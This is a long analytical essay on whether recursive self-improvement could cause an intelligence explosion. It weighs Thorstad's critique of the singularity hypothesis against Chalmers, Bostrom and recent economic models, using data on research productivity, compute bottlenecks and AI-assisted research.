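World population is a famous case in which hyperbolic growth did not continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to historical population estimates and found that it reached infinity in November 2026, which is now a few weeks away. The curve fitted the estimates well. A simple hyperbola with that end date, starting from the actual population of 1.6 billion in 1900, gives 3.9 billion for 1975, when the actual figure was about 4 billion. For early October 2026, the same hyperbola gives about 2 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

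Thorstad uses human population growth to show that a quantity can grow hyperbolically for a long time and then stop. He cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The earlier growth plausibly fed on itself, since more people can grow more food and invent more tools, which keeps more people alive. This feedback weakened largely because people in most countries chose to have fewer children. In Chalmers's terms, this was a motivational defeater, the kind of obstacle he considers most likely to prevent a singularity.

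The lesson applies mostly to people who extrapolate from past growth, and less to Good or Chalmers, who argue from a mechanism. Thorstad also describes the eventual effect on population as relatively modest. That seems wrong, because growth that falls far short of infinity can still have very large effects. A rise from 1.6 billion to 11 billion is almost sevenfold, and people have already transformed much of the planet.

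### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He attacks only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude, and he gives five reasons to doubt it:

1. The claim is extraordinary, by which he means that it starts with a low probability, so only strong evidence could make it credible.
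2. Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond where the easily fooled ones have already taken the bait.
3. A single bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up, is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power and the other quantities that have been improving so fast.

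He expects AI researchers to have the same trouble finding ideas as human ones, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who looks for them. A small decline in research productivity would matter little for modest progress beyond current knowledge, but it would compound over many cycles of self-improvement. The earlier calculation supports his point, since gains that shrink by a twentieth per generation never lead to more than seven times the starting level.

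Thorstad's reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity, but as he says himself, they don't make it impossible. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions "implausible", and in the published version he changed this to "undersupported", which better fits what he shows. His reasons also leave open where the slowdown would begin. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thinks foreseeable supplies of energy would last for many generations of AI more intelligent than people. If growth stalls only after machines have reached a hundred times human intelligence, Thorstad's reasons could all be sound and there would still be the superintelligence Chalmers describes. Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on the low probability he starts from, and readers who find the claim less extraordinary will find his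 other reasons less decisive.

### Turing as evidence

Thorstad argues that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from one moment in the history of computing. Skeptics can accept that greater ability led to disproportionately better designs at that moment, but they deny that this would continue through a long series of self-improvements, and a single observation cannot show that it would. Chalmers also picked a very favourable moment, because in the early days of computing nobody had yet used up the easy ideas or run into serious bottlenecks. Diminishing returns would be hardest to see in that period.

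Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet far less able to design a computer. If design ability grew in proportion to intelligence, they should have been better at it than he was.

Chalmers could reply that his argument works for any self-amplifying capacity, so he can drop intelligence and speak only of design ability. Thorstad anticipates this reply. He answers that Turing was arguably a much better designer than the average person, and that designing a computer is good evidence of this. He adds that it is unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything. This last point seems the most damaging of Thorstad's objections, because the proportionality thesis concerns designers who produce better designers, and the machine in the Turing example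 designed nothing.

### Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance

Bostrom gives more detailed evidence than Chalmers. Thorstad examined every specific suggestion he could find in Bostrom's chapter and concluded that they describe improvement but don't show that it would be large and sustained enough for an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's suggestions plausible. If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, its makers could probably improve it quickly at first, for example by simulating the neurons in less detail to make it run faster. But Bostrom concedes that these improvements may soon bring diminishing returns. A system could also gain by absorbing more content, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Developers have since trained language models on a large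 part of the text on the internet, which made the models much more capable but did not produce a sudden superintelligence. Finally, a system could run on more or faster hardware. But decades of exponential growth in hardware have not produced an intelligence explosion, and many experts expect that growth to slow.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly objects that the gains from unused hardware and content can happen only once, and that developers seem to have used up most of them already. The commenter thinks the case for a fast takeoff must therefore rest on an enormous increase in optimisation power. In every row of the table above, however, optimisation power grows in step with intelligence, which alone gives exponential growth at best.

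Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight into software could take AI to superintelligence in a single leap, or that a system whose general reasoning passes some threshold could apply that reasoning to its own design and improve rapidly. Thorstad regards both ideas as restatements of the singularity hypothesis. They may be true, but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

That leaves Moore's law, the source of the hyperbolic growth in the worked example. Thorstad objects that Bostrom misreads its history in two ways. First, the effort behind Moore's law did not stay constant. By a leading estimate, the same doubling took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Second, the number of transistors doubled, which is not the same as intelligence doubling.

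A difference in units weakens the objection about effort. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of capacity, whereas the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed to double capacity. If capacity doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many units as a doubling in 1971, so effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000 even though effort per doubling rose. With recalcitrance falling at this slightly slower rate, the system in the worked example reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been increasing, but this is true only if recalcitrance is measured per doubling.

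His objection about transistors is much stronger. Each doubling of hardware may add the same number of points of intelligence, much as it adds a roughly constant number of Elo points to a chess program. Each further gain of that size would then require another doubling, and the effort needed for a doubling has risen eighteenfold. Recalcitrance would therefore be rising, and if the trend continued, Bostrom's equation would not produce even exponential growth. Whether Bostrom's example leads to an explosion therefore depends mainly on whether transistors or chess ratings are the better guide to intelligence.

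A defender of the singularity hypothesis might try to avoid that question by counting researchers instead. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, however intelligent each copy is. If design effort depends on the number of copies, it could grow as fast as the hardware even though intelligence doesn't. This idea has become central to recent defences of the hypothesis.

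### Copies of Ava

The paper *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "cdkg", includes a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth. The model's default assumption is that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

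A commenter on the forum disputed this, arguing that asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas does not produce ideas five times as good, and that the copies lack the variety of training and background that human researchers bring. Cdkg replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI laboratory. If the laboratory could duplicate her, the copies would start with no new ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems in parallel. New engineers would bring variety, but their average quality would fall as the laboratory hired more, because it would hire the best ones first. The commenter accepted that a few extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

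Neither of them had measurements to settle the disagreement, which is about the very large numbers of copies that an intelligence explosion would need. A laboratory could train its AI researchers differently from one another for more variety, but producing them would then take more resources than plain copying. Cdkg also conceded two errors in figures that the draft took from an earlier study, so the draft's numerical results need checking before anyone relies on them.

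### Chalmers's reply to his commentators

Chalmers had faced some of these objections ten years before Thorstad's working paper, when a journal published 26 responses to his article. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum increase at every step, so the series in his argument could not reach a limit in this way. His answer is logically correct, but the stipulation does not show that real systems will keep achieving the minimum. Chalmers acknowledged that one could still question the premise that each system will produce a sufficiently improved successor.

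McDermott had also doubted that any method of improving AI could be extended without limit. Chalmers did not expect a single method to be enough; he thought systems would find new methods as they became more intelligent. He compared the space of possible minds to a landscape of hills. A designer who takes only small steps upwards can get stuck on a low hill, but one who sees a higher hill some distance away can leap to it. Nobody knows how many such hills there are or how far a designer could see.

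Chalmers called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He had no conclusive argument that superintelligence was possible, though he thought it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities. Thorstad's paper in effect provides the criticism Chalmers had asked for, and nothing in Chalmers's 2012 reply answers it.

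The reply contains a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. Even if AI systems could not become much better thinkers than the best people, they could become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, with its hundreds of geniuses, did in five years. He thought the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog. Thorstad's objections to the thesis don't apply to this argument. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits still do, since faster thinking would not, for example, have made the Manhattan Project's uranium plants run faster.

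### Whether Thorstad sets the bar too high

The hypothesis that Thorstad rejects requires growth to accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and firmly in control of human destiny. In a footnote, he separates it from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris writes that under this hypothesis the change takes months or years at most. Chalmers allowed decades, so evidence against an explosion within months would not refute him. His argument still requires his proportionality thesis to hold for long enough.

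*Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better support and is less exposed to the recent philosophical criticism. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an unsigned abstract for a talk, takes a similar position. The speaker considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models by enough to matter for safety. Some defenders of stronger growth also accept diminishing returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues build diminishing returns into an economic model, find that automating research can offset them, and derive a condition under which growth becomes faster than exponential.

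The defenders have to some extent retreated to an easier claim, and Thorstad can fairly say that it supports less. People who expect a singularity soon have reasons to pay for cryonic preservation, or to press AI companies for binding promises to share enormous profits, but these reasons weaken if growth is slower. Slower growth also weakens the case for Bostrom's expectation that a single AI project would come to dominate the world, because rival projects and governments would have more time to respond.

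But the weaker claim is still substantial. In the table of growth rates, the system with constant recalcitrance grows only exponentially and never reaches infinity, yet it becomes ten times as intelligent in under four years. To rule that out, Thorstad would have to show that recalcitrance rises steeply within those four years. His objections concern growth over many orders of magnitude, and he allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

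## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

Economists have long measured how much harder research becomes as a field advances, so it is partly an empirical question whether recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI further, would rise steeply within a few years. Most of their data concern crops, medicines and computer chips, but some recent studies cover software and AI. Self-improvement could slow because new ideas become harder to find. It could also slow because research needs other inputs, such as chips or experiments, that AI systems cannot increase as fast as they can copy themselves.

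### Elasticity and the Jones model

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1 per cent more bakers and produces 0.6 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.6.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones used elasticities to describe how research produces new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI. In its usual form it is:

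dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train a system to the same standard with half the computing power. L is research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas raise A. λ is the elasticity of new ideas to labour, which is often below 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The elasticity of new ideas to the existing stock of ideas is 1 − β. Existing ideas can help research by serving as tools, or hinder it because the easy discoveries have already been made.

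Suppose the number of researchers stays constant, and the stock of ideas, A, starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The later growth of A then depends only on the elasticity of new ideas with respect to A.

| Elasticity of new ideas to the stock | Growth rate once A reaches 100 | Time A takes to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 per cent a year | 180 years |
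| 1 | 10 per cent a year | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 100 per cent a year | 18 years |

If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate of A falls over time, although A keeps rising. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially. Above 1, the growth rate rises on its own, and with an elasticity of 1.5, A reaches infinity after 20 years.

This changes once AI systems do the research. Suppose they replace human researchers completely, on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, so the elasticity of new ideas to A becomes λ + 1 − β, which exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. When a field grows steadily, r is the growth rate of its technology divided by the growth rate of its research effort, so each doubling of effort goes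 with r doublings of the technology.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, ideas are getting harder to find, and progress by a fixed human staff would slow down. But r is 1.6, so progress would accelerate if AI researchers multiplied with each improvement. This is why defenders of the explosion hypothesis emphasise that a laboratory can copy AI labour. Records of human research are also relevant to the dispute because they provide evidence about r.

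### Falling research productivity

The best-known data on diminishing returns to research come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of university graduates. For Moore's law, they added up the relevant spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, which produced the eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad cites. Since the pace of doubling stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years.

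The factor by which research grew depends on which spending one counts. It is 8 under the narrowest count for the whole industry and 352 for Intel and AMD alone. The higher figure is misleading, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and much of the later growth in its research came from taking a larger share of the industry's work.

Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity almost everywhere else they looked. The last column below is 1/β, which equals r under their assumption that λ is 1.

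| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Sales of listed US firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips have the smallest β by a wide margin. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because firms expanded their research rapidly and used up ideas quickly, not because ideas there run out unusually soon. The eighteenfold drop, which critics often cite, is therefore poor evidence against an explosion. If twice as many transistors could run twice as many AI researchers, an r of 5 would be far above the threshold, and even the extreme count for Intel and AMD gives about 2.6.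 That loop would turn slowly, though, because better chips must be manufactured before they can run anything. The crop figures are much more discouraging for defenders, because with an r of 0.2 no amount of copied labour would produce an explosion.

Research productivity has not always declined. By one of two measures, research on cotton yields became slightly more productive. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less productive. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. A field can evidently get easier before it gets harder, so an r measured in the early years of AI may not hold later.

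The estimate for the whole economy is also uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones model to the same team's annual data for 1948 to 2014 and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data were about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. The data did not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the researchers counted had no effect on productivity.

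Since nobody believes that research has no effect, the measure is more likely at fault. It is based on spending on "intellectual property", which includes films and music. Erdil and colleagues think similar doubts apply to the other fields. Readers who already believe that research drives productivity can still conclude that ideas get harder to find, but these data don't prove it.

### Estimates for software and AI algorithms

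Software is closer to what a self-improving program would work on. Erdil and colleagues compared four ways of estimating r. The crudest divides one growth rate by the other. Linear regression works better when there is plenty of data, and with even more data, one can fit a model that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. For fields with few observations, they start with a wide range of possible values and use the data to narrow it.

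One of their cases is Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. They tracked how much less computing power successive versions from 2013 to 2024 needed to play equally well. Efficiency mostly rose slowly, but it jumped in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. A method that assumes smooth progress would handle that jump badly.

Two later papers describe the results differently. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that Erdil and colleagues found that returns could exceed the threshold, though the evidence is imperfect and varies across kinds of software. Cunningham and colleagues report that software and AI algorithms have historically fallen short of self-sustaining acceleration "without additional feedback loops". Both can be right, because progress with a fixed human staff fades if β is positive, whereas self-sustaining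 acceleration with AI labour depends on whether r exceeds 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop even without additional chips, because the measured returns suggest that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model its speed and size. Their model depends on r and three other quantities: how much full automation speeds up research at the start, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Because both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), as Davidson and Houlden note, the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

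The crudest of the four methods shows how uncertain r is for AI. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected, each year staff at leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If research effort triples every year, r depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. In the table, "pretraining" is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

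| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, another study | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The threshold of 1 lies in the middle of the range of estimates for r. If effort only doubles each year, every estimate rises by nearly 60 per cent, and only the one for small models stays below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 in their rough calibration and still find the whole feedback loop too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

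As with Intel, the estimate of r depends on how narrowly effort is measured. For a chess program, one could count only the few people who write the best engines, or everyone who studies game-playing programs. The narrow count usually grows much faster in a young field, so it gives a lower r. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If some of the past progress came from that added computing power, an r calculated from staff numbers alone overstates the researchers' contribution. If the number of AI researchers grew while computing power stayed fixed, they would achieve less than that r predicts.

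### When part of the work cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so research is only ten times faster. If AI instead makes that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, so research is a little over five times faster.

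A tenfold speedup would still be large, as a defender of the singularity framing can fairly point out, because it would fit a decade of research into a year. But it would be a one-time gain, and research would not keep accelerating unless the time spent waiting also shrank.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect within the algorithms themselves. If training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's cost to zero only halves the total. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall. Other improvements are already close to their limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

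Human judgement could be a bottleneck of this sort. Some researchers think AI systems lack "taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. If people still had to make those choices, a million copies of an AI programmer would have to wait for a few people to decide what to work on. Copying removes the bottleneck only if the copies can do the whole job. Evidence can settle whether they can, and Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of their technical advances that AI systems produce.

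### Experiments and training runs

Eth and Davidson examine two bottlenecks that would remain even if AI did all the thinking. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They reply, in the online summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Both could therefore get faster as research advances. If each generation halved the training time, a 90-day training run and all its successors would fit into 180 days, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

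That works if each run trains a system of the same standard. A laboratory that wants a more capable system will use at least some of the gain for capability instead of speed, and if it uses all of it for capability, every run still takes 90 days. The same problem arises for experiments. Whitfill and Wu calculate how many experiments near the size of its leading model a laboratory can run by dividing its computing power for research by the computing power it uses to train that model. A better algorithm makes both the experiments and the leading model more efficient, so the number of such experiments stays the same.

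Defenders reply that laboratories could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model and point out that a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't change whether growth explodes. To change that, AI researchers would have to become steadily better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

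Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. Some improvements apparently help mainly at large scale, so small tests would miss or undervalue them. If so, part of past algorithmic progress also depended on the growth in training compute and would fade if that growth stopped.

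Laboratories could largely settle this from their own records by checking how often the results of small experiments held up in full-size models. This is probably the defenders' reply that could be tested most directly with existing data, but those data are private.

### Data and the limits of prediction

AI systems also need data to learn from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. On this view, some gains, such as those from filtering internet text more carefully, can happen only once. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that most algorithmic progress lets systems learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems might help produce the specialised data used in later stages of training. They found almost no estimates of what laboratories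 spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how scarce it is.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) makes a more general theoretical argument that data and hardware limit any intelligence, however good it is at redesigning itself. He starts from Bostrom's equation and shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear. To find out whether it would rise, he examines prediction, which he considers part of any intelligent system's ability to improve itself.

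His model is a system that reasons by Bayes's rule. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Such a system can get better at prediction in four ways:

1. It can calculate the revision more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start from a better prior. But the prior is whatever the system believes before it has seen any data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
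4. It can get more informative data, but it has to collect them from the world, and the cost depends on the world as well as on the system.

An AI system can improve only to a limited extent by rewriting its own code. After that it needs better hardware and data. If these become harder to get as the system improves, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) rises and the intelligence explosion fails.

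The four limits are real, but a limit slows growth only when a system gets near it. An exact calculation by Bayes's rule is far beyond any computer for most realistic problems, which leaves a lot of room for better approximations. By one measure Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Benthall does not say where such gains would end.

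His point about the prior is right for a single system but weaker for a line of successors. A researcher, human or artificial, can test several network designs on real problems and keep the one whose built-in assumptions suit the world best. The next system then starts with a better prior because its design was chosen using data from those tests.

The argument about data is the strongest of the four, though its strength varies by subject, as the contrast between Go and drug trials showed. A program can easily check a mathematical proof or time a piece of code. Benthall's limit may be distant if AI research is mostly like writing faster code, but it is already close if the research needs full-size training runs to learn anything important. Benthall calls his paper a refutation of Bostrom in its subtitle, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

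### Chips and revenue

More chips would relieve several of these bottlenecks at once, and revenue from better AI could pay for them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this loop in their economic model, where more capable systems bring in more revenue to spend on the computing power and data that produce still more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop already operates within individual AI companies.

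A feedback loop that depends on new hardware would run much more slowly than one of pure software, because it requires building chip factories, data centres and power stations. Spending can't triple every year for long, because five years of tripling multiplies it by 243, and even a very large economy would run out of money to invest. Political resistance could slow construction further. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

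AI companies' accounts provide limited evidence for this loop. The companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors have paid for most of their spending because they expect later profits. Past growth in chips therefore partly reflects investors' expectations, and it can't show that better AI pays for its own expansion. A defender who relies on revenue has also given up the claim that an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed set of computers, and with it the prospect of superintelligence within days or weeks.

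### Whether labour can replace computing power

The central question in the dispute over experiments and chips is whether extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as heating oil can for a shortage of gas, and complements if it cannot, as with left and right shoes. AI researchers with few chips might design their experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them, which would make labour a substitute for chips. Or they might run out of experiments they can run and sit idle, which would make the two complements.

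Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Whitfill and Wu work out what each value of σ would imply if AI systems could fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed:

- If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and growth explodes if r exceeds 1.
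- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. If staff account for a third of the research effort, r must exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour alone cannot cause an explosion, because computing power caps the total research effort.

The hundred-day project illustrates the last case, with a σ of 0.5 and a cap of ten times the original speed. In that case, an explosion would require new ideas to make further ideas so much easier to find that research would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and nearly all the evidence on research productivity is against it.

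They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in this period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, σ is 2.58, meaning that when labour became 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. This makes the two strong substitutes.

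The other version accounts for the growing size of the leading models. Its second input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, rather than raw computing power. Cheaper chips do not make these experiments cheaper if the models grow faster than chip prices fall. Statistically, this version adds training compute to the calculation. The relative price of labour then explains almost nothing, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. This version therefore rules out an explosion, although it uses the same 27 observations as the version that supports one.

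Both answers rest on weak data. Headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. For many of the years, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Their weakest figure is for research compute, which they set at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs used only 10 per cent.

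The size of the fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. Assuming a constant fraction is a particular problem for the version with experiments, because the number of near-full-size experiments then never changes in the data, and the calculation has to estimate how companies trade labour against experiments without that variation.

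The simpler version has a weakness too. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across different samples and prices, but when they calculated the price of computing power another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, but too close to it to count as evidence for complements. I would not put much weight on either number, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

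An experiment inside a laboratory would be more informative than old accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If they expected almost as much progress from doubling researchers alone as from doubling both, computing power would not be much of a bottleneck at present. But the managers would be judging only a doubling, whereas an intelligence explosion on fixed chips would multiply AI labour by thousands, and computing power could run short long before then.

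## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now

AI systems already help people build better AI systems. The most explicit public estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, is that this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on productivity self-reported by employees of one company, and using a higher published figure for the pace of algorithmic progress would raise it above the threshold.

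### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In the Jones model, feedback runs only from existing algorithms to new ones. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then find better algorithms. Their condition sets a minimum for the combined strength of the two loops.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while staff and chips stay fixed. The first loop makes new improvements arrive 0.5 per cent faster. In the second loop, the same rise makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability makes improvements arrive 0.2 per cent faster, which adds 0.4 per cent. Together, the two loops make improvements arrive 0.9 per cent faster.

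That is not quite enough. If efficiency stood at 100 and was rising by 10 a year, it was growing at 10 per cent. At 101 it rises by 10.09 a year, which is only 9.99 per cent. If each 1 per cent of capability added 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2, the total would be 1.1 per cent, and growth would speed up to 10.01 per cent. The flow of improvements has to rise by a larger percentage than efficiency itself. Writing ε(x, y) for the elasticity of x to y, the condition is:

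ε(improvements, algorithms) + ε(improvements, capability) × ε(capability, algorithms) > 1

These elasticities can change, so a loop may pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it.

The second loop also requires only one capability, skill at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is a narrow one, in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy grew at about the same pace as before.

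### Where the 15 per cent and the 9 per cent come from

To apply the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it to require that the product of three factors exceed 1. The first factor, r, is the returns to research effort. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year.

The second factor is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, models trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. On that assumption, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

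The third factor is how much one more point raises research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they worked out how large the increase would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. An increase of 0.065 points would then raise it by 1 per cent, which would produce another 1 per cent of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

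The estimate starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from using Claude. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

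At 9 per cent, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency still leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. Steady growth in staff would therefore eventually produce more than twice as much algorithmic progress as it would without the loop.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The staff were also asked about their own work, but research needs computing power as well. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Their method treats an input's share of costs as its elasticity, so quadrupling what the staff produce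 would then raise total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

But the recent rate may be higher than the average. If staff became only 10 per cent more productive over the first eight points and made the rest of the fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent rate would be more than 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising, and this is their main reason for not ruling out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

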